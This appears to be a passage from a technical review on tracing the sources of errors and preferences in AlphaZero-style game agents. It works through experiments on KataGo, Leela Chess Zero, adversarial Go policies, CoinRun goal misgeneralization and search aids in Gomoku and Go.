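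$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

Here $s'_a$ is the position after move $a$. They then computed the KL divergence between $\pi_v$ and $\pi_p$, where $\pi_p$ is the move probabilities that the search derives from its visit counts. The divergence therefore compares the value output with the whole search, not with the raw prior. If the search corrects a fault in the prior, the divergence will not reveal it. Comparing the network's two outputs would require replacing $\pi_p$ with the prior.

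The divergence can also be large when nothing is wrong. Suppose a position has five legal moves, one of which wins, and the value output is perfect (+1 for the win and −1 for the others). The formula gives the winning move a probability of only 65%, so a search that puts every visit on it has a divergence of 0.43. If all five moves win and the search puts every visit on one of them, the divergence is 1.61, although any of the five is consistent with the values.

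In tic-tac-toe, a version of the agent that started its training games from random positions made almost no large value errors, yet its divergence was higher than that of ordinary AlphaZero. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy, but the flatness of $\pi_v$ could also produce this result. Counting the positions where one method picks a winning move and the other a losing one would avoid this problem.

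Their evidence of value errors is easier to interpret because tic-tac-toe is small enough to check every legal position against its true result. After 500,000 training games, AlphaZero played optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value output had a squared error above 3 (out of a possible 4) in about 4% of legal positions. In those positions, it confidently predicted a loss for a player who was winning, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited during training.

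To find such positions in the larger games, they had a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing its least likely move. They collected endgame positions where the squared value error exceeded 1. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe this produced 10,241 positions, with an average squared error of 2.63 and an average divergence of 1.41. Connect Four produced 52,768 positions, with averages of 2.36 and 0.975. Because the positions were selected for their errors, these averages are a poor guide to how often the network is wrong in ordinary play.

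The search hides these faults because it seldom enters the positions where they occur, and when it does, it can often reach the end of the game and use the real result.

### The symmetry test

Some errors show up without any knowledge of the true result. A tic-tac-toe board has the same value after a rotation or a reflection, and swapping the players' pieces reverses the sign of the value. If $\sigma(s)$ is a rotated or reflected copy of position $s$, the squared difference

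$$\left(v(s) - v(\sigma(s))\right)^2$$

should be zero. Grupen and colleagues used this difference to choose extra training positions, and did not report separately how often the network failed the test.

If an agent picks the safe move in 85 of 100 positions but in only 60 of their mirror images, the scoring can't be causing the difference, because it is the same for both sets. The network is the most likely cause, although a search that breaks ties by taking the first move on its list could also favour one side of the board. Comparing the network's priors and values on both sets, without the search, rules that out.

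The experimenter must check that the copies are equivalent. A chess position has a valid left-right mirror image only once neither side can castle, and swapping colours in Go requires the komi to change sides too. A failure reveals a fault, but the test can't detect a network that undervalues sharp positions by the same amount in every orientation.

### Comparing the network with an exact solver

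To tell A from B in the dice game, we need the true value of the sharp move. An exact solver can compute it, but only for positions simple enough to solve. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses Go endgames in which safe stones divide the unsettled parts of the board into small, separate battles. Its solver analyses each battle on its own and combines the results, so it can solve problems whose solutions are more than 60 moves long.

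The test set began with 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. A modified version of these problems keeps the same local values but separates the battles more clearly. The test set also included 126 positions from games in which the solver played perfectly from nine of the modified problems, and 371 positions from simplified versions of a problem called C.11. A move counted as correct if it was among the solver's optimal moves.

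The experiment varied both the network and the search. The strong network had 18 blocks of layers and a self-play Elo rating of about 13,500, while the weak one had six blocks and a rating of about 7,100. The table shows the percentage of correct moves, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (22) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
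| Modified problems (22) | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Perfect games (126) | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| C.11 subsets (371) | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

On the original problems, adding 100 visits gained 3.6 percentage points with the weak network and 15.4 with the strong one. Here the effects of the network and the search depend on each other, since a search can use its visits well only if the network directs them to relevant moves and evaluates the results correctly. But there are only 22 problems, so each accounts for 4.5 points, and the difference between the two gains is two to three problems.

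Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network had done about as well with no search. A tester who had only the weak network might conclude from the slow improvement that these problems simply need more search, when most of the difficulty lies in what the network has learned.

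The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as the search grew. This resembles lookahead pathology, but Husna and Müller suggest that in several endgames the program found correct moves partly by chance. A larger search can then turn a lucky success into a failure without being worse in general. Both networks failed on one of the C.11 positions at every budget.

Small error rates per move can add up over a game. Using the strong network and 500 visits, KataGo played the solver from the same positions. It kept the win in 90.8% of the matches from the perfect games, even though it had found a correct move in 98.3% of those positions with only 100 visits. It won every match from the C.11 subsets.

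### When the network can't tell winning moves from losing ones

KataGo's search failed on the original problem C.3, where only the move K1 wins. Husna and Müller let it run for more than 200,000 visits and recorded each move's win rate, utility, lower confidence bound and visit count. J13 had a high prior, but its standing fell as the search went on. F11, a losing move, started with a low prior but became the preferred move and received almost all the visits after the first 25,600. K1 rose for a while and then fell back. The estimated win rate of every move stayed below 40%.

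The prior can't be the main cause of this choice, because the search shifted from the move with the high prior to one with a low prior. The scoring can't be the cause either, because KataGo's bonus for points can't make up for a certain loss. That leaves the network's evaluations of positions further down the tree. Even after a very long search, these evaluations failed to show that K1 wins.

In the modified problem C.11, the winning moves are G13, L4, P9 and Q17. KataGo found P9 after about 1,600 visits, but with a deeper search the value of P9 dropped and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. Losing moves kept high win rates throughout, so C.11 looked won whatever KataGo played, whereas every move in C.3 looked losing. Changing the rule for choosing the final move would not reliably help in either problem, because the visits, values and confidence bounds all depend on evaluations that don't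 separate winning moves from losing ones.

Husna and Müller also describe something closer to a strategic preference. In endgames with long corridors of similar value, the network often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. They don't give a rate for this, but they measure a related tendency. In some positions, the solver can identify a move with the highest "incentive", the amount by which a move improves the position in the sense of combinatorial game theory. On the 345 C.11 positions with a single best incentive, the strong policy always kept the win but chose a best-incentive move only 72.8% of the time. With 100 visits, the figure was 73.8%. The weak network's policy chose a best-incentive move 55.1% of the time.

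Search hardly affected how often the strong network chose the move with the highest incentive, whereas replacing the weak policy with the strong one raised that rate by almost 18 points, which suggests that the preference comes from the network. But when several moves win, the scoring barely rewards the network for learning which has the highest incentive, as with the slow wins in Hex. Husna and Müller say their experiments weren't detailed enough to explain the tendency fully.

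They propose measuring errors in the win rate separately for winning and losing moves. A similar measurement can test for a preference. For positions of kind $K$, such as those that follow a safe move, let

$$b_K = \frac{1}{n_K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_K}\left(v(s_i) - v^*(s_i)\right)$$

where $v^*$ is the solver's score. An error that is the same for every kind of position doesn't affect the choice between them. If $b$ is −0.02 after safe moves and −0.12 after sharp ones, however, the value output favours safe moves by 0.10 more than it should.

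The safe and sharp positions in this comparison should have the same true result. The value output learns from games between imperfect players, so a won position that such players often fail to win correctly gets a value below +1. A gap between $b_\text{safe}$ and $b_\text{sharp}$ therefore shows that the network departs from perfect play in a particular direction, but the network may still have learned its target.

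### When search overturns a correct first choice

Chess offers far more solved positions, because endgame tablebases list the result of every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with the tablebases on all non-trivial positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. To keep the search repeatable and close to AlphaZero's, they ran it on a single thread and switched off a feature that stops exploring unpromising moves early.

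In endings with a king and a pawn on each side, the strong network's policy made 20,884 mistakes in 4.7 million positions without search and 423 with a search of 400 simulations. An early network from the same training run, 60 updates after random play, made 474,896 without search and 41,763 with it. In five of the six four-piece endings, the strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the early network made with 400 simulations.

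Mistakes clustered where training examples were probably scarce. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws, and the strong policy made mistakes in about 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the won positions. A general preference for wins built into the scoring is unlikely to explain this gap, because the same agent was often more accurate in drawn positions than in won ones in other endings.

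Haque and colleagues then examined individual mistakes. In each row of the table, the first move wins and the second only draws. The priors and values come from the network, and the last column describes the search.

| Winning and drawing move | Priors | Values | Choice of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qg1 and Qa1 | 0.097 and 0.107 | 0.348 and 0.007 | Correct after a few simulations |
| Kd3 and Kc3 | 0.284 and 0.323 | 0.850 and 0.914 | Correct from about 12,000 simulations |
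| Kb5 and Kd6 | 0.073 and 0.070 | 0.271 and 0.283 | Wrong at first, then correct |
| d4 and Kb3 | 0.356 and 0.348 | 0.105 and 0.146 | Wrong up to 1,600 simulations, correct from 2,700 |

In the last two positions, the policy alone plays the winning move, but a small search replaces it with the drawing one. The table suggests that this error comes from the network's value output. In all four positions the early search favours the move with the higher value, and it goes wrong when the value output ranks the moves wrongly. A simple on-off test would wrongly identify the search as the source, because adding it makes the agent choose the wrong move. Replacing the value output with tablebase results while keeping the search settings would confirm that the value output is the source, because the search would then find the win at once.

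The policy's correct choices were also made by very narrow margins. It preferred Kb5 to Kd6 by less than 0.003, which is weak evidence that it had learned the right move. In both positions the larger search recovered because the network evaluated later positions more accurately than earlier ones. With d4, the average value jumped after about 2,200 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. KataGo's search did not recover in C.3 because the evaluations stayed wrong as far as the search could reach.

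### An opponent trained to find the fault

No solver can handle a full game of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for faults in KataGo by training another program to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's policy output to predict the reply. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

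Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It induced the policy output to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

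A new adversary, trained against the protected version, uses a different exploit. It lures KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. It won all 1,048 games when the protected version played without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Without the passing rule, KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

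The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by playing better Go. For most of each lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so it wasn't trading the win for something else that its scoring rewards. Since KataGo also loses without any search, a search setting can't be the root cause. More search reduces the losses but doesn't eliminate them.

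Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the circle was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Later training on circular positions changed those same channels in a similar way. This links the weakness to a particular place in the network, though they present it as a starting point for further study, not a full explanation.

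Adversarial play is limited as evidence of a preference because the adversary steers the game towards positions where KataGo fails. A 97% win rate shows that the fault exists and that an opponent can trigger it reliably, but not how often KataGo misjudges circular groups against ordinary opponents, who rarely create them.

### Does the weakness survive a different network?

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from circular positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the retrained networks when they used even a little search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network using 4,096 visits.

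Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly: KataGo's continued training on such positions, nine rounds in which the network and the adversary took turns improving, and a network of a different design. In each case they trained a new adversary against the finished network.

| Network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
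|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on circular positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The most informative swap replaces the convolutional network with a transformer. KataGo and the other Go programs known to have the weakness use convolutional networks, though for two closed-source programs this is only probable. These networks process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which then fails on large circular groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely on games it played against itself, and estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

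The transformer still lost to circular attacks, so the weakness doesn't require convolution. Even the original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that choose moves the same way it does. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would be immune.

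Swapping the architecture tests only whether the weakness disappears when self-play, tree search and the goal of winning stay the same. The win rates in the table don't rank the networks by vulnerability, because each network faced a different adversary with a different amount of training, and the transformer was a weaker player to begin with.

After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary against the resulting network. It won 81% of games when the network used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary from the final round still won 42% at 65,536. Both exploited circular groups, so if a tester had tried only the separate adversary, the fault would have seemed to disappear with a moderate amount of search.

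Another exploit, which doesn't involve circles, leads KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. An adversary using this exploit won 91% of games at 512 visits against a December 2023 network. The network's input includes which moves the rule forbids, so the failure lies in how the network uses that information.

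### Removing the network

Swapping one trained network for another does not rule out a fault that both share. A more drastic experiment is to remove the network and check whether the preference disappears. PUCT still needs priors and values to run, and the simplest substitutes are equal priors for all legal moves and a value of zero for every unfinished position.

Replacing one output at a time is more informative. In explanation C of the dice game, equal priors would make the agent play H, because its values already favour H and only the unequal priors keep the search from choosing it. In A and B the priors are already equal, so the agent would still play S. Setting the values of unfinished positions to zero is a much cruder change, because a short search may then reach no finished games and simply follow the prior.

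*Terminal Fano 4-fold Hypersurfaces via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Truter, 2026) reports a removal experiment outside games. Fano hypersurfaces are geometric objects that mathematicians hope to classify completely. Six whole numbers describe each family of four-dimensional Fano hypersurfaces, and Truter searched for combinations that give hypersurfaces with only mild, "terminal" singularities. Such combinations are rare but tend to lie close together.

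All three versions of the search kept a queue of candidates, repeatedly took the one with the highest priority, and tested the neighbours that differ from it by 1 in a single number. They differed in how they set priorities. The first used a fixed rule that gave a new find a priority of 1 and any other candidate half the priority of the point the search had reached it from. The second used a small neural network that learned during the search, and added random noise to its output. The third kept the noise but replaced the network with a simple formula that rewarded finds and penalised long gaps without one. Each search ran for 10 million steps, and each version with noise was run five times.

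| Priorities set by | Families found | Hard-to-reach families |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 113,922 | 0 |
| Network and noise | 81,823 | 79 |
| Simple formula and noise | 114,417 | 1.4 |

A family counted as hard to reach if its degree, a measure of its size, was above 200 and it was at least 10 steps from every other family that the same search had found or started from. Removing the network cut the number of hard-to-reach families found per run from 79 to 1.4, but raised total finds by 40%. The network therefore gave the search a preference for isolated regions over crowded ones, where finds are easy. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the network made the search worse.

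Truter concludes that the network, not randomness alone, is responsible for reaching isolated families. The large difference supports this, but the measure of isolation may exaggerate it. Isolation is measured against the families each search found, so a search that misses many families can make the ones it finds look isolated. At least some of the isolation is real, since in one case the fixed rule failed to reach such a family in 10 million steps, even starting from its nearest known neighbour. Measuring isolation against the combined finds of all the searches would show how much of the difference remains.

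The experiment also lacks a version with the network but no noise, so it can't show whether the network would reach isolated families without noise or would need noise to escape from crowded regions first. The search is best-first and never averages values or counts visits, so the result doesn't show how a network would interact with MCTS. It does show that a removal test can identify what a network contributes even when that contribution lowers the overall score.

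### Two preferences in one agent

All these tests treat the network as a single unit at some point, but its outputs may reflect different things learned in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear case in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it gave the only reward and ended the level.

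The agent was trained with PPO, which trains a policy (the "actor") with the help of a value function (the "critic"). It uses no look-ahead search, and the critic is not used to choose actions after training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. At least two explanations fit this behaviour, as the agent may have learned to move right or to reach the wall.

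To find out what the critic had learned, they recorded its output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. A map of how much each part of the image affected the value highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin.

Then they made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. But it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell afterwards. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. In the original levels, all three goals led to the same behaviour, so the agent's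 training performance would not have revealed the difference.

The scoring was correct throughout and the agent used no search, so the cause was a combination of the network and its training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

In CoinRun, the actor alone chooses the actions, so the critic's different preference never appears in the agent's behaviour. An AlphaZero-type agent uses both outputs to choose its actions. If its policy favoured moving right and its value output favoured the wall, it might run through the wall with 10 simulations and stop there with 10,000, using the same weights. Replacing the whole network would change both preferences, but combining one network's policy priors with another's values would show which output the agent's behaviour follows at each number of simulations.

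## What does the network absorb from the search and scoring used in training?

Swapping parts of a finished agent can show which part now produces a preference, but not where the preference came from, because the network learned from the other parts. The policy output learns to match visit counts, which depend on the search settings, and the value output learns from games that the search played. A preference that began in the search can therefore remain in the network's weights after the search has changed.

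### How a search setting becomes a learned habit

PUCT-V, the exploration rule that favours moves with varied evaluations, gave a volatile move about 490 of 800 simulations and a steady one 310, although both had the same value and prior. If an agent trained with this rule and its policy output matched the visit shares exactly, with nothing else changing, the policy's probability for the volatile move would rise from 0.50 to 0.61 after one round of training, 0.71 after two and 0.79 after three.

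If the developers switch to ordinary PUCT, the agent will still prefer the volatile move. When two moves have equal values, PUCT divides its visits in proportion to the priors, so the volatile move gets 79% of them. More training won't remove this preference, because the visit shares used to train the policy already match its predictions. A swap experiment would trace the preference to the policy output. The agent does store it there, but searching with PUCT-V first caused it, and retraining from scratch with PUCT-V would bring it back.

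*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) notes that the temperature also applies to the policy's training target. A low temperature can therefore strengthen such a habit. At a temperature of 0.5, the target after the first PUCT-V search would be 0.71 instead of 0.61.

Training on visit counts can also remove a bias. In explanation C of the dice game, the priors were 0.8 for the safe move and 0.2 for the slightly better sharp one. If the policy learned the visit shares exactly and the values stayed fixed, searches of 800 simulations would put the sharp move ahead in the fourth round, while searches of 50 would take 15 rounds. Training with few simulations per search can therefore leave an old preference in the weights much longer.

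The value output learns from the results of training games, which depend on the search used to play them. If an agent with 50 simulations loses a theoretically won sharp position three times in ten, the value output should learn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network then undervalues the position compared with an exact solver, because the search budget in training was small. Scoring can also affect what the network learns. SAI's networks, for example, may have learned to favour larger wins because their training rewarded them.

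### An aid switched on and off in training and testing

An experiment called Cross-Phase Prior Intervention measures how much of a behaviour the network absorbs from the search. The experimenters added a tactical aid to AlphaZero-type agents in 9×9 Gomoku (five in a row) and 19×19 Go. They switched the aid on or off independently in training and in testing.

The aid is a fixed set of rules that scores each move by the strongest pattern it creates or denies the opponent. In Gomoku, making or preventing five in a row scores 1,000. An "open four", a row of four with both ends free, scores 200, and lesser threats score 80 or 40. In Go, capturing stones scores 1,000 and rescuing stones from immediate capture scores 200. The program marks the most urgent moves as forced. In Gomoku, it marks every move that scores at least 200, but in Go it marks a capture or a rescue only if it is the only one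 of its kind, since a player who can capture either of two groups doesn't have to capture a particular one.

The aid has a soft and a hard form. The soft form raises the priors of useful moves but leaves every legal move available:

$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\,e^{b(s,a)}}{\sum_u p(u \mid s)\,e^{b(s,u)}}$$

Here $p$ is the network's prior, $q$ is the prior the search uses, and $b$ is a bonus computed from the threat score. For a Gomoku move that prevents five in a row, $b$ is 2.4, which multiplies the prior by 11 before rescaling. If no other move gets a bonus, a prior of 0.02 becomes 0.18.

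The hard form removes every move at the root of the search tree except the forced ones and sets their priors in proportion to their threat scores. When no move is forced, it acts like the soft form. Both forms change only the priors at the root. The aid is not part of the network's inputs, the scoring or the training loss, so the network can learn from it only through the visit counts and games that the aided search produces.

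The experimenters trained agents with no aid, the soft aid or the hard aid, and could test each agent under any of these three settings. They repeated the training three times for each game and regime, and the three agents in each repetition started from identical random weights. Every test used a search of 32 simulations, so agents tested with "aid off" still used ordinary search rather than the network alone.

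The test positions required a defensive move, such as blocking a row or saving stones. A separate program, which could not use the aid's code, worked out all the correct moves from the rules. Grading the agents by the aid's recommendations would have favoured agents that copied it. The list of correct moves had to include any move the aid would force, but it could include others. The experimenters also counted calls to the aid and found none in 31,878 decisions recorded with it off. Switching the aid on did not change the network's outputs.

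The final test gave these rates of correct defence.

| Game | Aid during training | Aid off in test | Hard aid on in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | None | 13.8% | about 100% |
| Gomoku | Hard | 26.3% | about 100% |
| Go | None | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Go | Hard | 33.8% | about 99.6% |

Training with the aid nearly doubled the rate in Gomoku and raised it from almost nothing to a third in Go, even after the experimenters removed the aid. On this test, the networks learned about as much from the soft aid as from the hard one, so the learning doesn't depend on deleting moves. The near-perfect rates in the last column come from the hard aid rather than from what the network learned. When the aid finds a forced move, it allows only correct moves, so these rates mainly confirm that it works as intended.

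### Splitting the effect into parts

Let $R_{te}$ be the rate of correct defence, where $t$ is 1 if the agent trained with the hard aid and $e$ is 1 if the aid is on during the test. The Gomoku results give three quantities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Learned residual} &= R_{10} - R_{00} = 26.3 - 13.8 = 12.5\\
\text{Online effect} &= R_{01} - R_{00} = 100 - 13.8 = 86.2\\
\text{Interaction} &= R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00} = -12.5
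\end{aligned}
$$

The learned residual is what training with the aid left in the network. The online effect is what the aid adds to an agent that never trained with it. (The experimenters report 12.6 points for the residual, presumably because they did not round the rates first.) Together, the three account for the whole difference between an agent that always had the aid and one that never did:

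$$R_{11} - R_{00} = 12.5 + 86.2 - 12.5 = 86.2$$

Comparing only those two agents in Gomoku gives a gain of 86.2 points, and crediting all of it to learning would overstate the learned part almost sevenfold. In Go, the same comparison gives a gain of 99.1 points, three times the learned residual of 33.2. Switching the aid off in the trained agent lowers its Gomoku rate by 73.7 points, which shows how heavily the agent still depends on the aid but not whether its network has learned anything.

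When both agents score about 100% with the aid on, the interaction must be about equal to the residual with its sign reversed, so a negative interaction was almost inevitable. The experimenters interpret it as a sign that the aid has less to add once the network has absorbed part of the behaviour. That is true, but finding out whether training and testing with the aid can reinforce each other would require a weaker aid, or a behaviour that the aid doesn't guarantee.

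### What the Gomoku and Go networks learned

In Go, the policy's average probability for correct tactical moves rose from 0.003 without training aid to 0.215 and 0.240 with the two forms of aid. The search gave those moves similar shares of its visits. In Gomoku, the hard aid raised the probability only from 0.025 to 0.034, although the rate of correct defence nearly doubled. The experimenters attribute this to small changes in the order of moves that already looked plausible, which led to different choices after 32 simulations. Comparing only the average probabilities would have missed most of the change in Gomoku. The results also don't show whether the preference would persist in a much larger search.

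In Go, the aided networks concentrated their probability on fewer moves than the unaided one did. In Gomoku, they spread it slightly more widely and still defended better, so the aid did not simply make the policies more decisive.

A separate test tracked one set of Gomoku agents through training. Before training, each agent defended correctly in 4 to 7 of 271 positions. By the end, the agent trained with the hard aid defended correctly in 47 (17.3%), the agent trained with the soft aid in 22 (8.1%) and the unaided agent in none. Because the agents started with similar scores, differences in their initial networks are unlikely to explain the gap, although chance in a single training run could still have influenced the result.

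The advantage almost disappeared in patterns that were absent from training, such as broken rows and threats in corners. The hard-aid agent found a correct defence in 67 of 1,500 such positions and the unaided agent in 48, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. If the positions were independent, chance would produce a gap that large roughly 7% of the time. With the hard aid switched back on, every agent found a correct defence in 1,461 of the positions, so the aid could solve almost all of them. The networks had apparently learned particular patterns rather than a general rule to block threats.

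The soft aid also became less reliable in these unfamiliar positions, producing correct defences in about 97% of them before training but only 55–61% afterwards. A fixed bonus has less effect when the network is confident in another move. For example, multiplying a prior of 0.001 by 11 gives only about 0.01. A network can therefore learn a behaviour well from an aid that is too weak to guarantee it.

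These agents were weak. The Go network trained on only about 1,300 games, and three runs per regime are too few to estimate reliably how much the results vary. The test also measures a skill, not a preference, since defending is the only correct choice. The experiment shows that a search aid can leave a habit in the weights, but the effect may be much larger or smaller for matters of style or in stronger programs.

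### Changed targets or changed positions?

The aid can reach the network by two routes. Leaving out the value term and the penalty on large weights, training minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log p(a \mid s)$$

where $d$ is the distribution of positions in the training games and $\pi$ is the target computed from visit counts. The aid changes $\pi$, because it moves visits towards defensive moves. This is the target route. It also changes $d$, because blocking a threat prolongs the game and leads to positions that an unaided agent would seldom reach. This is the trajectory route, and it can teach behaviour that the aid never recommended.

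The experimenters propose a way to separate the routes but did not carry it out. They would collect positions from aided and unaided games, then search every position again both with and without the aid. They would train a separate network on each of the four resulting combinations of positions and targets. For a fair comparison, the training sets would have to match in how often positions repeat and in the targets for the value output.

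If an unwanted preference comes from the targets, recomputing them with different search settings should remove it, even on the old positions. If it comes from the positions, new targets alone won't be enough, and the developers will need more varied games.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran the closest existing comparison. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, a puzzle game, simulated robot control and 9×9 Go. Some versions used the full search only to compute policy targets, and others used it only to choose actions during training. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

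| Use of full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step lookahead for targets) | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Targets and actions in training | 90.3% |
| Targets, actions in training and actions in testing | 100% |

Better targets added 21.8 points and better actions 20.0. Using both added 43.6, only 1.8 more than the sum, so the two contributions look almost independent, though medians across such different tasks need not add up. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because a network that learns from better targets also plays better in later training games, which changes the positions it sees. The proposed experiment would avoid this by training on fixed sets of positions. A further limitation is that Hamrick and colleagues measured scores, not preferences.

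Search during testing contributed only the last 9.7 points for MuZero, while the Gomoku agent dropped 73.7 points without its aid. The two figures measure different things, since MuZero's networks had trained for a long time on the same kind of search that the test removed, whereas the Gomoku aid applies an exact rule to patterns the network has never seen. The benefit of search also depends on the task. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, compares trained networks at different search budgets. Longer searches improved play far more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man, and the benefit in Go persisted throughout training, so the Go network never absorbed everything that a longer search could find.

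### A preference can move during training

Lovering and colleagues found that in Hex the search discovered strategic concepts before the network learned to represent them. Early in training, an agent may therefore show a preference only when it searches, and later it may show the same preference without search. A claim about where a preference is stored therefore needs to specify the stage of training.

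The search can change between those stages even when its budget is fixed. *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* found that AlphaZero agents in a four-in-a-row game made better value estimates and planned more deeply as they trained, and that both improvements contributed causally to playing strength.

Search depth can grow under the same settings because a more selective network concentrates the simulations on fewer lines. With 64 simulations, the search reaches about three moves ahead if they divide evenly among four moves at every position, and about six if they divide between two. If an agent becomes less inclined to capture pieces as it trains, its network may have learned to value captures less, or its search may now be deep enough to include the opponent's reply. Limiting the later agent's search to the earlier depth would help distinguish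 these explanations, although it would also change how the search distributes its simulations.

### Two outputs from one body

Researchers often call the layers that the policy and value outputs share the body, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls the two outputs "heads". Write the body's weights as $\theta_b$. Training adjusts them according to

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial l_{\text{policy}}}{\partial \theta_b} + \frac{\partial l_{\text{value}}}{\partial \theta_b}$$

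plus the term that keeps weights small. A search setting that alters only the policy's targets therefore also changes the layers that the value output depends on. If the body learns to distinguish quiet positions from sharp ones because the visit counts differ between them, the value output can start to use that distinction too. A new scoring rule can affect the policy in the same way, before it has had any effect on the search.

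A result from Connect Four is consistent with this, but doesn't prove it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests a variant called AZAL, which adds a loss term that trains a policy prediction on an exact solver's moves. In self-play, AZAL first departed from the solver's moves an average of 5.3 moves into a game, compared with 0.9 for ordinary AlphaZero. The added term applied only to the policy, yet the value output's error was also slightly lower on average. The policy training may have improved the value output through the shared layers. But AZAL also played better training games, which could have made their results easier to predict. It never played a perfect game, so even direct supervision from a solver did not remove all the faults of self-play.

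A tester can combine one network's priors with another's values by running both networks, but this won't show which training target shaped either output. To test that, they could freeze a network's body and retrain one head on new targets. If the preference changes, retraining the head was enough to change it. If it doesn't, the body may have lost information the head needs, such as the difference between two kinds of sharp position.

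### When the agent also learns the rules

AlphaZero's search uses a perfect simulator, which returns the exact position after every move. MuZero learns a model of the game instead, and this model is a fourth possible source of a preference. Even with accurate values, sensible priors and a large search budget, the agent could avoid a move because its model predicts the wrong consequences.

MuZero first turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state $z^0$. Its model then predicts the reward for an action and the next hidden state:

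$$(z^{k+1}, u^k) = g_\theta(z^k, a^k)$$

The policy and value outputs take the hidden states as input, not the real future positions. Training requires the model only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and the search's visit shares, not to reproduce those positions. Through the visit shares, the model also learns from the search, and a systematic bias in the visit counts can influence which features of the game it represents.

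*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested such models in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The study compared the total reward the model predicted for a policy over a limited number of steps with the true total. The predictions became less accurate the more the policy differed from the one that had collected the training data, and were generally not accurate enough to evaluate other policies well. This limits how much the search can improve on what the agent already does.

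The policy prior reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. This helps the agent perform well, but it can also preserve a habit. If an agent seldom plays sharp moves in training, its model is trained on few examples of what follows them, and its prior directs few simulations to them. The agent then keeps avoiding sharp moves, partly because it has avoided them before, and looks cautious even though nothing in its scoring favours caution and its value output may be accurate in every real position.

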